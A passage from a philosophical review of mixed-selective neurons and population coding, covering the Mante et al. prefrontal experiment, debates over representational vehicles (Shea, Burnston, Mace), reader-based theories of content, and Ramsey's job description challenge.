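Many neuroscientists now explain behavior with directions and movements in this kind of space. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, say this approach is coming to rival the older doctrine that the single neuron is the basic unit. Barack and Krakauer (2021), in *Two views on the cognitive brain*, contrast a "Sherringtonian" view with the "Hopfieldian" view they favor. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition by the signals that specific neurons send each other through specific connections. The Hopfieldian view explains it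 by movement through spaces of population activity, and treats the identity and wiring of particular neurons as secondary.

One reason for the change is that a population can behave regularly even when its individual neurons seem not to. Brain/MINDS's *Heterogeneous medial prefrontal cortex ensembles exhibit reproducible internal temporal dynamics during choice* (2026) describes recordings from mice doing a visual choice task. The prefrontal population's activity followed a similar path through its state space on each trial, while individual neurons responded in diverse ways.

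Even if the population is a good unit of explanation, single cells may also have content. It may take a whole sentence to explain why someone left a burning building, but the words in it still have meanings. To show that content belongs to populations, researchers would need evidence that the relevant variables are separate in the population but not in individual cells.

### Motion, color and choice in one population

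The best-known evidence of this kind is in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two macaques, A and F, watched a patch of moving red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main color, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of the motion and the balance of colors varied independently from trial to trial, so the irrelevant feature often favored the wrong target.

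The researchers recorded 388 single units and 1,014 multi-units in and around the frontal eye field. Most responded to some mixture of motion, color, context and the coming choice. A few responded to only one of these, but they were part of a continuum rather than a separate group.

Mante and colleagues first used principal component analysis to find the patterns of joint activity that account for the most variation in the population, and kept the first 12. They then used regression to find the direction, within the space defined by these patterns, that best tracked each of the four variables, and adjusted the four directions to be perpendicular.

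While the dots were on the screen, the population's activity moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. It also moved out along the motion and color axes, farther when the motion or color was stronger, and returned by about the time the dots vanished. The axes for motion, color and choice pointed in nearly the same directions under both cues, but the cue shifted all the activity along the context axis.

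Strong irrelevant motion moved the population farther along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did, even though it had almost no effect on the monkeys' choices. Many researchers had instead expected the brain to filter out the irrelevant feature before it reached the prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the motion signal, that the cue turned the motion axis toward the choice axis or the choice axis toward the motion axis, because neither axis turned enough.

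The evidence about color is less consistent. In monkey F, the pattern of activity for color closely resembled the pattern for choice, so early filtering of color remains possible in that animal. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* reports that, in a different task, the medial prefrontal cortex encoded the relevant stimulus but not the irrelevant one. Late selection may therefore be only one of the ways the brain selects relevant information.

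### How a network can ignore what it encodes

Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on a version of the task to find a possible explanation for how the same motion signal could drive a choice under one cue and not the other. Every unit received the motion, color and context inputs, and the training specified only the correct output at the end of the trial. The trained network reproduced the main patterns in the monkeys' neural activity, except that its motion and color signals lasted as long as the inputs did.

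Without motion or color input, the network's activity could rest at almost any point along a line, which Mante and colleagues call a line attractor. The activity's position on the line represented the evidence so far, and the two ends represented the two choices. A brief pulse of motion or color pushed the activity off the line, and it then settled back, though not always at the point where it started.

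Where the network settled depended on what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. In an invented example, each position has three coordinates, for choice, motion and color. A motion pulse moves the network by (1, 1, 0), and a color pulse moves it by (1, 0, 1). The selection vector is (1, 1, −1) under the motion cue and (1, −1, 1) under the color cue. To find the lasting movement along the choice line, we multiply the pulse by the selection vector, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results.

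| Pulse | Cue | Movement toward a choice at first | Movement after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Color | Motion | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Motion | Color | 1 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| Color | Color | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |

At first, each pulse has the same effect under both cues. Feedback among the units then strengthens the effect of the relevant pulse and cancels that of the irrelevant one. No single unit has a line attractor or a selection vector, because both depend on how the units influence each other.

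The network shows that this mechanism could produce the monkeys' behavior, but not that it does. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted simpler models directly to monkeys' prefrontal responses. A model in which the cue changed the feedback fit those responses no better than one in which the cue slightly changed the inputs.

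### What a second analysis found

Even the number of directions that encode a variable depends on the analysis. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalyzed the same experiment with a method that allows each variable several directions. They found that every variable needed at least two, and at least three in monkey A. The motion and color signals that had seemed to fade had persisted but rotated out of the single direction that the first analysis measured. The early and late signals came from the same broadly tuned cells rather than from separate groups.

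Aoi and colleagues also examined monkey A's errors on the trials with the weakest stimuli. When the monkey chose wrongly, the relevant stimulus they decoded from its neural activity tended to be the opposite of the one on the screen. This looks like misrepresentation by a population, and Aoi and colleagues suggest that the monkey misperceived the dots. But the display may briefly have favored the wrong answer, since most dots move at random when the motion is weak. The decoder may also have picked up some of the monkey's decision, because the patterns for motion and color overlapped with the pattern for choice.

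### Shea: a vehicle for each step

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives an account of what would make these signals representations. He starts with a task function, an outcome that a system produces reliably and that evolution, learning or design has favored. On his account, the system represents things if it achieves that outcome by carrying out an algorithm. Its internal vehicles must have a useful relation, such as a correlation, to the relevant features of the world, and the causal steps between the vehicles must suit those relations.

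Shea wants there to be a fact about how an animal represents its surroundings. Many algorithms could lead a monkey to choose the correct target. To find out which one the monkey uses, we have to look inside its brain for vehicles that carry the contents the algorithm requires, and for causal steps that match the algorithm's steps.

According to Burnston in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* (2021), Shea applies this account to the dots experiment. One vehicle represents the context, and another varies in two ways, one for motion and one for color. Processing turns these into a single quantity that drives the choice, and the irrelevant feature has little or no effect on it. Shea considers treating context and input as one vehicle but thinks this would explain less, because it would hide how the system does the task.

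### Burnston: a whole population with no separate parts

Burnston objects that the prefrontal population doesn't divide into the parts Shea needs. In Burnston's reading, Shea's account requires a distinct physical part for each content in the algorithm, and a distinct causal relation between parts for each step. The cells are too mixed to supply such parts, and the motion, color, context and choice axes come from an analysis of the whole population. Burnston asks why we should count one input vehicle with two dimensions rather than two vehicles, or one vehicle with three dimensions, including context. If the only reason to prefer one division is that it helps us understand the process, the division isn't a fact about the monkey's brain.

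Burnston also argues that the activity doesn't divide into stages. Every point in the space has a position on all four axes, so the population never represents the input without also representing the choice.

This second argument is weaker, because a position on the choice axis before any dots appear needn't represent a choice. Aoi and colleagues could decode the motion within about 150 milliseconds of the dots' appearance, but could decode the choice with over 95 percent accuracy only after 300 to 350 milliseconds. The two times are based on different standards of accuracy, but their order is what Shea's account predicts.

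Burnston finds further support in two studies of the orbitofrontal cortex. The activity of some cells there correlates with the value of each option, and the activity of others correlates with "chosen value", the value of the option the animal picks. In a standard model, one group of cells represents the options, and a second group uses the first group's signals to compute the chosen value.

*Capturing the temporal evolution of choice across prefrontal cortex* (Hunt, Behrens and colleagues, 2015) studied monkeys choosing between options that each had a benefit and a drawback, such as a delay. The researchers measured local field potentials, which reflect the summed electrical activity of many cells, and found a component that tracked how quickly this activity rose. The activity rose faster on high-value trials, when the monkeys also responded faster. Once the researchers accounted for this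 component, chosen value no longer helped to explain the firing of single cells. They concluded that the correlation between single-cell firing and chosen value was a by-product of how fast the population moved toward a decision.

One could reply that the cells represent chosen value through this speed. Burnston answers that the account of stages would still fail, because the signal wouldn't have its own place in a sequence of causes. But the values of particular options still helped to explain the cells' firing, so the result rules out one proposed representation but not others.

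In the second study, Rich and Wallis (2016) taught monkeys the reward values of four pictures and then had them choose between two at a time. The population's activity switched back and forth between the values of the two pictures. It switched more often when the values were close and when the monkey took longer to decide. Burnston takes this as evidence against a separate stage at which the brain compares the values.

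The switching may count against a fixed sequence of stages, but it also suggests that the same cells carried different contents from one moment to the next. This divides content over time, though not in the orderly way the standard model describes. Shea could accept this division if the algorithm considers each option in turn.

Shea could also treat the whole prefrontal population as carrying out one step of the algorithm, with its inputs and outputs represented elsewhere. Burnston replies that the algorithm would then leave out much of the interesting processing, and that mixed cells are common in other areas too. The second point isn't decisive, because two regions can both have mixed cells and still carry different information.

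### A weaker realism about vehicles

Burnston proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changes in the corresponding variables affect the system's activity in distinct ways, and if those effects enable it to perform its task. The vehicles can share all their cells. In monkey A, motion and color shift the population's activity in different directions, which helps explain how the monkey can act on one and ignore the other.

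This proposal can be tested. In monkey F, color and choice affected the prefrontal population so similarly that it may not have had a separate vehicle for color, even though the monkey could judge color. Perhaps another region represented color separately.

Distinct effects alone don't determine what the vehicles represent. In the two-cell code, X and Y have distinct effects on the pair, but so do their average and their difference. The choice between these descriptions depends on Burnston's second condition, that the effects help with the task. An animal comparing two foods needs the difference, while one that must remember each food's value needs X and Y. Burnston accepts that we can't identify the vehicles without knowing the task. He also suggests that his view may support only a limited realism, about representations closely tied to the environment and action.

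### Mace: which pattern is the vehicle?

Shea and Burnston both assume that vehicles are real. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (2025), argues that neither has shown this. The argument is also aimed at Frances Egan, who is a realist about vehicles but not about content. Scientists usually trust that something is real if they can find it again at other times, with other tools and in other individuals. But no two brains have the same cells with the same connections, and even one brain changes from moment to moment, so to find a pattern of neural activity again, scientists have to decide which similarities count.

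Neuroscientists solve this problem in practice by discarding detail. They smooth sequences of spikes, average over trials, or treat activity in roughly the same area as the same pattern. Mace thinks this is good scientific practice but weak support for realism. The brain might use the discarded details, and the procedure might group several different vehicles as one.

The dots experiment illustrates the concern. Mante and colleagues recorded most of their units in separate sessions, so they never observed the whole population whose path they plotted at one time. They also averaged over trials and kept only 12 dimensions. When they split the trials in half, the average paths from one half accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the other. The averages were therefore highly repeatable, but this doesn't show that the same pattern occurs on each trial. Later work found that the motion signal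 rotates instead of fading, which shows how much a description of the vehicle can change when an analysis keeps more detail.

A realist could appeal to experiments in which activating the pattern changes behavior. Mace replies that current methods change many things at once, so it remains unclear which of them affects behavior. Mace distinguishes two forms of the problem in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*. Researchers may not know a vehicle's boundaries, such as which neurons belong to a group. They may also not know which of several candidates is the vehicle, such as a group of neurons, the connections between them or molecules inside them. Mace describes these as gaps in our knowledge, but thinks they are serious enough to favor pragmatism about vehicles.

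Discarding detail is sometimes justified. Printed copies of a word differ in font and ink, and a reader can ignore the differences. Researchers could test whether the brain ignores the details they discard by activating two different sets of cells, each chosen to move the population's activity the same distance along its motion axis. If the monkey's choices changed in the same way each time, that would be evidence that the position on the axis matters rather than the identity of the cells. If the choices differed, the axis would leave out something the brain uses.

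### What this means for one mixed cell

Suppose a prefrontal cell fires faster for leftward motion, for red dots and under the motion cue. The table shows how each view applies to this cell and to a burst of firing when the dots are green and moving right.

| View | What the cell represents | What the burst would be |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells carry content | A conjunction, or some other mixture of the three | An error by the cell, if the mixture is absent |
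| Shea | Nothing separate, unless the algorithm has a step for which this cell is the vehicle | At most part of an error by a larger vehicle |
| Burnston | No one variable, though it contributes to the vehicles for several | A small push on the population, possibly along several axes |
| Mace | Not yet known, since its rate, the timing of its spikes or a larger pattern could be the vehicle | Not yet known |

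The last three views are compatible with the cell carrying information. Burnston notes that a cell can correlate with several variables, and that these correlations can still support a claim about information. But he thinks the cell has no single content that we can assign to it apart from the population.

Shea's view leaves more room for single cells to carry content. If the cell that tracks the average value of two foods by itself causes an animal to search elsewhere, the cell could be the vehicle for that step, even though it is mixed with respect to the two values. Its connections matter as well as its firing. A neuron whose only input about the foods comes from this cell can respond to their average value but can't recover the value of either one, even if a researcher can accurately decode both from the pair of cells.

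## Does the reader downstream settle what a mixed cell represents?

A mixed cell's firing affects other neurons, and their responses may help determine what the cell represents. On this view, to find out what Asaad and colleagues' prefrontal neuron represents, we need to know which later cells respond to its firing and when their responses help the monkey, as well as which combinations of object and rule make the neuron fire.

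### Content as a matter of use

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau discusses vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau holds that these responses determine what the calls represent, so the leopard call is true when running into a tree would help a monkey survive.

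Ruth Millikan developed this kind of theory in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and *Biosemantics* (1989). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to one or more consumers. Natural selection or learning has shaped the producer and consumers to work together. When a frog catches a fly, the producer is its visual system and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that shoot out its tongue.

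On Millikan's account, the content of the frog's signal depends on what the signal's consumer did in the past that explains why frogs still have that consumer. It caught food, and to do so in its usual way, there had to be food in front of the frog when the signal occurred. The signal therefore represents food. A drifting speck of dirt may cause the same signal, but specks never helped the consumer do its job, so a signal caused by a speck is an error. Millikan thus avoids the disjunctive content "food or specks".

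A single signal can also vary in more than one way. The direction and length of a honeybee's waggle dance vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees use both to find it. The dance has one content with two components. A neural population that carries two variables might have a content of this kind.

What the producer can detect limits what a signal represents, so the consumer doesn't determine content alone. Critics point out that a frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby. Millikan's theory might therefore imply that the frog's signal represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the signal could have this content only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that match those conditions, and nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries the necessary information. Many philosophers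 describe Millikan's theory as based on consumers alone, but Millikan rejects that description.

### Three readers of two cells

In the two-cell code, the cells fire at rates n₁ = (X + Y)/2 and n₂ = (X − Y)/2, where X and Y are the values of two foods. If X is 4 and Y is 2, the rates are 3 and 1. The table shows what three possible readers would get from the cells in this case and when X is 6 and Y is 0.

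| Reader | X = 4, Y = 2 | X = 6, Y = 0 | What the reader's result tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two rates | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 | X |
| Subtracts n₂ from n₁ | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | Y |
| Receives n₁ only | 3 | 3 | The average of X and Y |

A neuron could subtract if the first cell excited it and the second inhibited it through an intermediate neuron. The reader that receives only n₁ gets 3 in both situations, so it has access only to the mixture.

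The same activity can give one reader a wrong value and another a correct one. Suppose noise raises the two rates from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2. The adding reader gets 6 although X is still 4, while the subtracting reader gets the correct value of 2. Hacohen and Vishne note that a population can misrepresent one feature while correctly representing another because the directions for the two features are perpendicular.

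The activity may represent something different for a reader from what that reader can track perfectly. If the reader of n₁ makes the animal approach the first food, and the second food is rare, then Y is usually 0 and n₁ is usually half of X. On Millikan's theory, the activity could then represent, for this reader, the value of the first food, and be in error whenever the second food is present. The frog's signal likewise represents food, although the frog's eye detects only something small, dark and moving. But if the reader instead makes the animal leave areas where food is poor on average, the activity represents the average, and the second food causes no error.

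Pietroski thinks that a theory based on benefits to the consumer can assign a brain state a content too far removed from its cause. He imagines color-blind creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a mutation that gives them a brain state caused by red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the rising sun. Selection preserves the mutation only because the climb keeps them away from predators in the valley below. Pietroski thinks the state represents red, whereas the consumer-based theory suggests that it represents safety from predators. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to say that n₁ represents the average value of the foods, whatever its reader does with it.

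### The neuron with no axon

deCharms and Zador (2000) give an influential argument for considering readers in *Neural Representation And The Cortical Code*. They imagine two neurons in a visual area that processes motion. The neurons receive the same input and respond identically, but one has no axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's output, so it can't affect anything else. If this neuron represents anything, they argue, it does so only for the experimenter. They conclude that a representation needs both content, which they define as the information a signal carries, and function, the signal's effect on thought and behavior.

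Having an effect isn't enough for a neuron to represent something, either. deCharms and Zador give the example of a neuron that fires steadily ten times a second and keeps a circuit synchronized. The circuit would fail without it, but its firing is unrelated to what the animal senses or does, so they say it contributes to the computation without being part of the representation.

deCharms and Zador also discuss a neuron that responds to complex features of sounds. While the animal sleeps, the rest of the brain uses the neuron's firing only to trigger a startle response to loud noises. They conclude that during sleep the neuron represents only the onset of a loud noise. This makes content depend on how downstream readers are using the signal at the moment. The missing axon doesn't support a claim that strong. A fuel gauge still represents the level in the tank when the driver isn't looking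 at it. On Millikan's theory, content depends on how consumers have used a signal in the past, so the neuron could keep its richer content while the animal sleeps.

Researchers can sometimes distinguish a neuron that has readers from one that doesn't without disturbing the brain. Neurons are noisy, and noise in a neuron that drives behavior will affect that behavior, unlike noise in a neuron with no axon. In the two-cell code, fluctuations that raise or lower both cells together should therefore predict the behavior driven by the adding reader, but not that driven by the subtracting reader. This test fails if the neurons share noise, because a neuron with no influence will then predict behavior as well as the one that causes it. deCharms and Zador accept that researchers would then have to intervene.

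### What counts as a reader?

Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as whatever process or entity takes it up and performs the task in question. They distinguish three kinds of users. A whole animal may use a representation, as when a mouse finds its way, and one brain area may use the activity of another. The user can also be outside the animal, such as a security system that might identify people by patterns of electrical activity in their brains, regardless of what the activity represents for the people themselves. A state can therefore have several users, and its content can differ between them.

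In 2012, the philosopher Rosa Cao set a higher standard, arguing that a receiver of meaningful signals must be able to gain rewards from its environment by relying on them and must have some flexibility in how it responds. Few individual neurons seem to meet these conditions. The adding neuron in the two-cell example gets no food, and its inputs and connections determine its response. Cao concluded that signals between single neurons are at best weakly meaningful, and that representing the outside world requires the whole organism as a receiver.

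If Cao is right, the table of three readers describes three ways to process signals, and we have to ask what the animal does to find out what the signals represent. On this view, an animal that uses the sum to decide how long to search for one food and the difference to decide how long to search for the other is a single reader with two tasks. A defender of readers smaller than the whole animal could reply that Millikan counts the frog's tongue mechanism as a consumer even though it is also inflexible. *Locating representations in the brain* applies this idea to the cat, whose motor system uses signals from visual neurons tuned to the orientation of edges. Learning also gives circuits a limited kind of competence, since rewards can change which inputs they respond to.

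Cao's later work gives researchers a larger role. According to *Locating representations in the brain*, Cao now holds that whether the brain contains representations depends on the part representations play in research projects. But researchers must be able to re-identify a representation and show that changing it affects how the system functions. They should also ask whether the system uses the structure that their tools extract. In the 2022 talk *What are representations for?*, Cao lists "carrying info for a user" as part of one of at least four notions of representation, and suggests that this notion might connect facts about wiring with facts about behavior.

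In the same collection as Cao's paper, Millikan argues that neuroscience doesn't need a special concept of representation. She thinks the remaining work is to find out what uses the supposed representations in the brain, and how.

### Do brains read only some of the available information?

A successful decoder doesn't show that anything in the brain reads out the same information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) criticize what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. Researchers train a decoder on labels they choose, and it can use any difference between the patterns, including differences that have no effect on the rest of the brain. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein recommend linking what researchers decode to behavior. For example, if the brain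 uses the patterns to sort pictures into two categories, people should categorize a picture faster when its pattern is farther from the boundary between the categories.

*Locating representations in the brain* describes a related argument by Gessell, Geib and De Brigard that decoding from brain scans can't distinguish between properties that always occur together and provides no adequate account of misrepresentation.

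Many researchers use only linear decoders, assuming that a downstream area could do something similar. Baker and colleagues think this restriction is too strict if single neurons can combine their inputs nonlinearly. They think it is too loose if connections are sparse, because a decoder has access to every recorded cell, while a downstream neuron would receive input from only some of them.

Recordings from two connected areas can show which activity patterns in one area are related to activity in the other. *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace* (Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues, 2019) reports simultaneous recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) and the next visual area (V2) of anesthetized macaques. The researchers subtracted each neuron's average response to each stimulus and used the remaining fluctuations in V1 to predict those in V2. A few directions of V1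 activity, meaning patterns of joint activity across its neurons, predicted V2 as well as the full V1 population did. Predicting a separate group of V1 neurons took more directions. The directions that predicted V2 differed from those in which V1 fluctuated most.

In the two-cell code, the equivalent finding would be that the sum of the cells predicts activity in the next area but the difference doesn't. A researcher could then decode both X and Y from the cells, but only X would appear to reach that area. The evidence from V1 and V2 is correlational, and the two areas may share other inputs. The researchers also recorded only some V2 neurons, and V1's other targets may depend on different directions.

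Studies of the motor cortex have linked some directions of activity to a known output, the muscles. A monkey waiting to reach for a target keeps its arm still, although many of its motor cortex neurons are already active. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) suggest an explanation in *Cortical Activity in the Null Space*. If a muscle responds to the sum of two cells' rates, one rate can rise while the other falls by the same amount without moving the muscle, as when the rates in the two-cell example change from 3 and 1 to 4 and 0. The researchers used activity during movement to estimate which directions of cortical activity affected the muscles. Activity during preparation lay mostly in the other directions.

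Preparatory activity can be useful even when it doesn't affect the muscles. It helps determine the movement that follows, so other neurons must use it, or later activity must develop from it. The muscles are therefore the wrong reader for working out what it represents. Activity that has no effect on one reader may still affect others.

Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) propose a more direct test in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior*. They distinguish the information that neural activity carries about a stimulus from the part of it that also informs the animal's choice. If an animal uses the activity, it should make more errors on trials when the activity indicates the wrong stimulus. Because a link between activity and errors could still come from a coincidence of timing or shared noise, they also recommend imposing chosen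 patterns of activity and testing whether the animal's choices change as predicted.

Two such interventions would distinguish the three readers of the two-cell code. The table shows how much each reader's result would change.

| Intervention | Adding reader | Subtracting reader | Reader of n₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both rates by 1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Raise n₁ by 1 and lower n₂ by 1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |

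If an animal's choice changes only when both cells become more active, the choice depends on the sum. Stimulating the first cell alone would be much less informative, because it changes every reader's result by 1. Even the full experiment would show only how the animal uses the cells, not why.

### Does the researcher's interest choose the content?

Hacohen and Vishne argue that facts about readers can't determine what a mixed population represents. Their argument has five steps:

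1. Representation is exclusive, so to represent X is to represent only X. A neuron that represents red, for example, is mistaken if it fires for anything else.
2. Neuroscientists say that a single population state represents both X and Y, as when they say that a prefrontal population represents both motion and color.
3. A state can have two exclusive contents only if it has each one relative to something different, such as a biological function or a downstream effect.
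4. Nature may provide both functions or both effects, but it doesn't single out one of them and leave out the other.
5. Researchers do single one out, by focusing on it. What a neural state represents therefore depends partly on their interests.

Hacohen and Vishne compare representation to legal marriage. Someone could be married only to Ann under one country's law and only to Beth under another's. They say that if the two countries merged and the new country allowed only one spouse, the person would no longer count as legally married to either. They think a theory that considers both readers of a population together faces the same problem.

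The fourth step is open to challenge. While the countries remain separate, both marriages are valid at once, each under its own country's law, whether or not anyone focuses on one country. A lawyer who examines both sets of records doesn't annul the marriages, because considering two countries together doesn't merge them. In the same way, the two-cell activity can represent X for the adding reader and Y for the subtracting reader at the same time, and both are facts about the brain.

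Marriage depends on laws that people make, but the same point applies to physical quantities such as speed. A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at 0 kilometers per hour relative to the train and 100 relative to the ground. Speed is exclusive in the relevant sense, since the passenger has only one speed relative to each. But both speeds are objective, and neither depends on which one interests a physicist.

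Hacohen and Vishne consider an attempt to settle what a mixed cell's state represents by appealing to two evolutionary histories or two downstream effects. They reply that there would still be two histories or two effects. This would be a problem if the state had to have one content independent of any reader, but someone who says it represents X for one reader and Y for another has already rejected that requirement.

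Giving this reply means conceding that "this population represents X" is incomplete until we specify a reader, so the content isn't intrinsic to the population's activity. The reply also makes many current claims about representation provisional, because researchers often don't know which circuits use the activity they decode. Finally, it requires readers to be objective parts of the brain, because if researchers' interests determined the boundaries between readers, those interests would again help to determine content.

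The reply doesn't imply that content is subjective. Rathkopf argues in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity* that the amounts of information neuroscientists measure in neurons are relative, and treats their objectivity as a separate question. Brette holds in *On the notion of information in neuroscience* that information makes sense only in conjunction with a particular observer. If another part of the brain can be that observer, Brette's claim is compatible with the reply.

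We could also deny that one vehicle has two contents. The sum and the difference of the two cells' rates are different physical quantities, and either can change while the other stays the same. The sum could be the vehicle for X and the difference the vehicle for Y, much as Burnston allows distinct vehicles to share all their cells. Each vehicle would then have only one content, which would remove the conflict with exclusivity. But the two rates have infinitely many weighted sums, so we need a reason to count only some of them as vehicles. The obvious candidates are the sums that later circuits use, so readers matter on this account too. Hacohen and Vishne instead treat the whole population state as the vehicle.

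The first step also needs more support. If a state represents red, firing for something green is an error about color, but the same firing could still be correct about motion. Hacohen and Vishne need to show that having one condition for being correct rules out having another, but in the example of red they assume that there is only one.

It is also unclear how literally to take the attributions in the second step. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery say that we shouldn't take neuroscientists literally when they ascribe content to brain states. If they are right, then when neuroscientists attribute two contents to one population, that is weak evidence that the population has two contents in the exclusive sense. Hacohen and Vishne cite Favela and Machery's survey and acknowledge that neuroscientists may not think of representation the way philosophers do.

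Other philosophers have debated whether researchers' interests can help determine content. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander doubts that saying they can is a stable alternative to dualism, naturalism and the denial that content exists. To answer this doubt, Hacohen and Vishne would need to explain what the researcher's focus adds. If natural facts already make the activity carry X for one reader and Y for another, a researcher who focuses on one reader seems only to choose which fact to report. If those facts don't provide any content, it is hard to see how a researcher's attention could give the neurons any.

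Theories that base content on natural facts face a similar question. Frances Egan sees a pragmatic element in Shea's theory because it bases content partly on causal explanation, and Shea counts this among the most challenging criticisms of his book. Egan's own view is that content is only a gloss, and in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies object that vehicles are difficult to identify. Hacohen and Vishne face a version of this problem because their argument requires X and Y to have the same vehicle.

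### Mixed readers, many readers and a regress

Real readers are unlikely to add or subtract exactly. If a neuron multiplies the two rates by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, it gets

(w₁ + w₂)X/2 + (w₁ − w₂)Y/2

The neuron gets X alone only if the weights are equal, and Y alone only if they are equal in size but opposite in sign. With weights of 2 and 1, it gets 1.5X + 0.5Y, which is another mixture. With weights of 1 and 0.9, it gets 0.95X + 0.05Y, which is nearly proportional to X. No particular amount of Y marks where the neuron stops being a reader of X.

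On a theory based on function, the small contamination from Y is an error if the neuron contributes to behavior that succeeds when its response follows X, and the error may be too small to matter. The large contamination is harder to interpret, because the neuron may be a poor reader of X or a good reader of the new mixture. If its output feeds into other mixed cells, looking one step downstream doesn't identify the content, and we have to follow the signals until some behavior succeeds or fails because of X, Y or the mixture.

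A signal with many readers can still have one content. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, every beaver that hears it dives for cover, and all of them benefit for the same reason. But the targets of a cortical neuron may use its firing for different purposes. A defender of reader-relative content can accept that the firing represents something different to each target, and Baker and colleagues accept a similar pluralism. The number of contents is still limited, because a reader needs both a connection to the cell and a task that depends on the signal, and an arbitrary decoder on a researcher's computer has neither.

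On Baker and colleagues' definition, a user only has to take up a signal and perform a task. The frog's tongue mechanism, for example, doesn't need to understand that food is present, only to respond in a way that has fed frogs in the past. The definition therefore avoids a worry they consider, that appealing to a reader puts a small person inside the head. If a signal has content only because something interprets it, the interpreter may seem to need contents of its own, and those would need another interpreter.

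Even with the regress stopped, a cell's readers are hard to find. Prefrontal neurons influence each other in loops, so those readers may also be among the sources of the cell's input. Burnston notes that Shea avoids this difficulty by rejecting the requirement that later vehicles "read" earlier ones.

Hacohen and Vishne also face a regress, because researchers' interests are themselves about something. If those interests get their content from neural representations, and neural representations get theirs partly from researchers' interests, the explanation is circular. Hacohen and Vishne avoid this by limiting their conclusion to the representations that neuroscientists attribute to the brain and leaving open whether thoughts have content of their own. But then the content of a researcher's thoughts must come from something other than neural representations of this kind.

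Theories based on use also have trouble with states that only become useful later. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorized the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The memory has little effect on how the person responds to the language until they learn more of it. On these theories, a mixed cell that the brain keeps in reserve for tasks it hasn't yet learned would likewise have information but no content, unless being kept in reserve counts as a use.

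## Are mixed-selective neurons representations at all?

The disputes over vehicles and readers are mostly about what a mixed cell or population represents. The philosopher William Ramsey thinks we should first ask whether it represents anything. Ramsey has argued since 2003 that many of the states neuroscientists call representations do not function as representations. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of the 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey distinguishes explaining how a state gets its content from explaining what it does that makes it a representation.

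Ramsey illustrates the difference with a compass. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, which is why it has content about north. But the needle is a representation because people use it to find out which way they are facing. Someone could understand the magnetism without knowing that people use the needle this way. No one inside the brain reads a neuron as people read a compass, so a neuroscientist who calls its firing a representation has to explain, in causal terms, what the firing does that makes it a representation. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

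Ramsey thinks that a neuroscientist who says only that a state switches on in certain conditions and then causes something else has described a relay rather than a representation. Similarly, a biologist who calls a structure in the body a pump, but explains how it pumps only by saying that it absorbs a chemical, has described a sponge.

Ramsey sees two ways to fail the challenge. A theorist can say that some part of the brain interprets the state, which leaves interpretation unexplained. Ramsey thinks Millikan's theory of producers and consumers has this problem, at least on one reading. A theorist can also set such weak requirements for the state's job that almost anything would meet them, which is Ramsey's complaint about Dretske.

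### Receptors and firing pins

In a later chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey criticizes the receptor notion, which holds that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Neuroscientists often call such states detectors. Reliable causation can't be enough for representation, because lightning reliably causes thunder, but thunder doesn't represent lightning.

Dretske's 1988 account adds that a state must have the function of indicating what it represents. Suppose several states in an animal's brain depend on the presence of a predator, and learning gives one of them control over fleeing because of that dependence. Dretske would say this state has acquired the function of indicating predators. It represents a predator even when a shadow sets it off, so the account allows for error.

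Ramsey replies that a gun's firing pin also meets both of Dretske's conditions, as Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*. The pin's movement reliably depends on the trigger, and gunsmiths include the pin for that reason. Yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger, and saying so would add nothing to saying that it passes on the trigger's movement. Ramsey draws the same conclusion about the visual cortex cells that neuroscientists call edge detectors. Ramsey thinks neuroscience could carry on much as before if researchers called these cells relays. In Favela and Machery's survey, neuroscientists were already more comfortable saying that brain activity responds to a stimulus than that it represents one.

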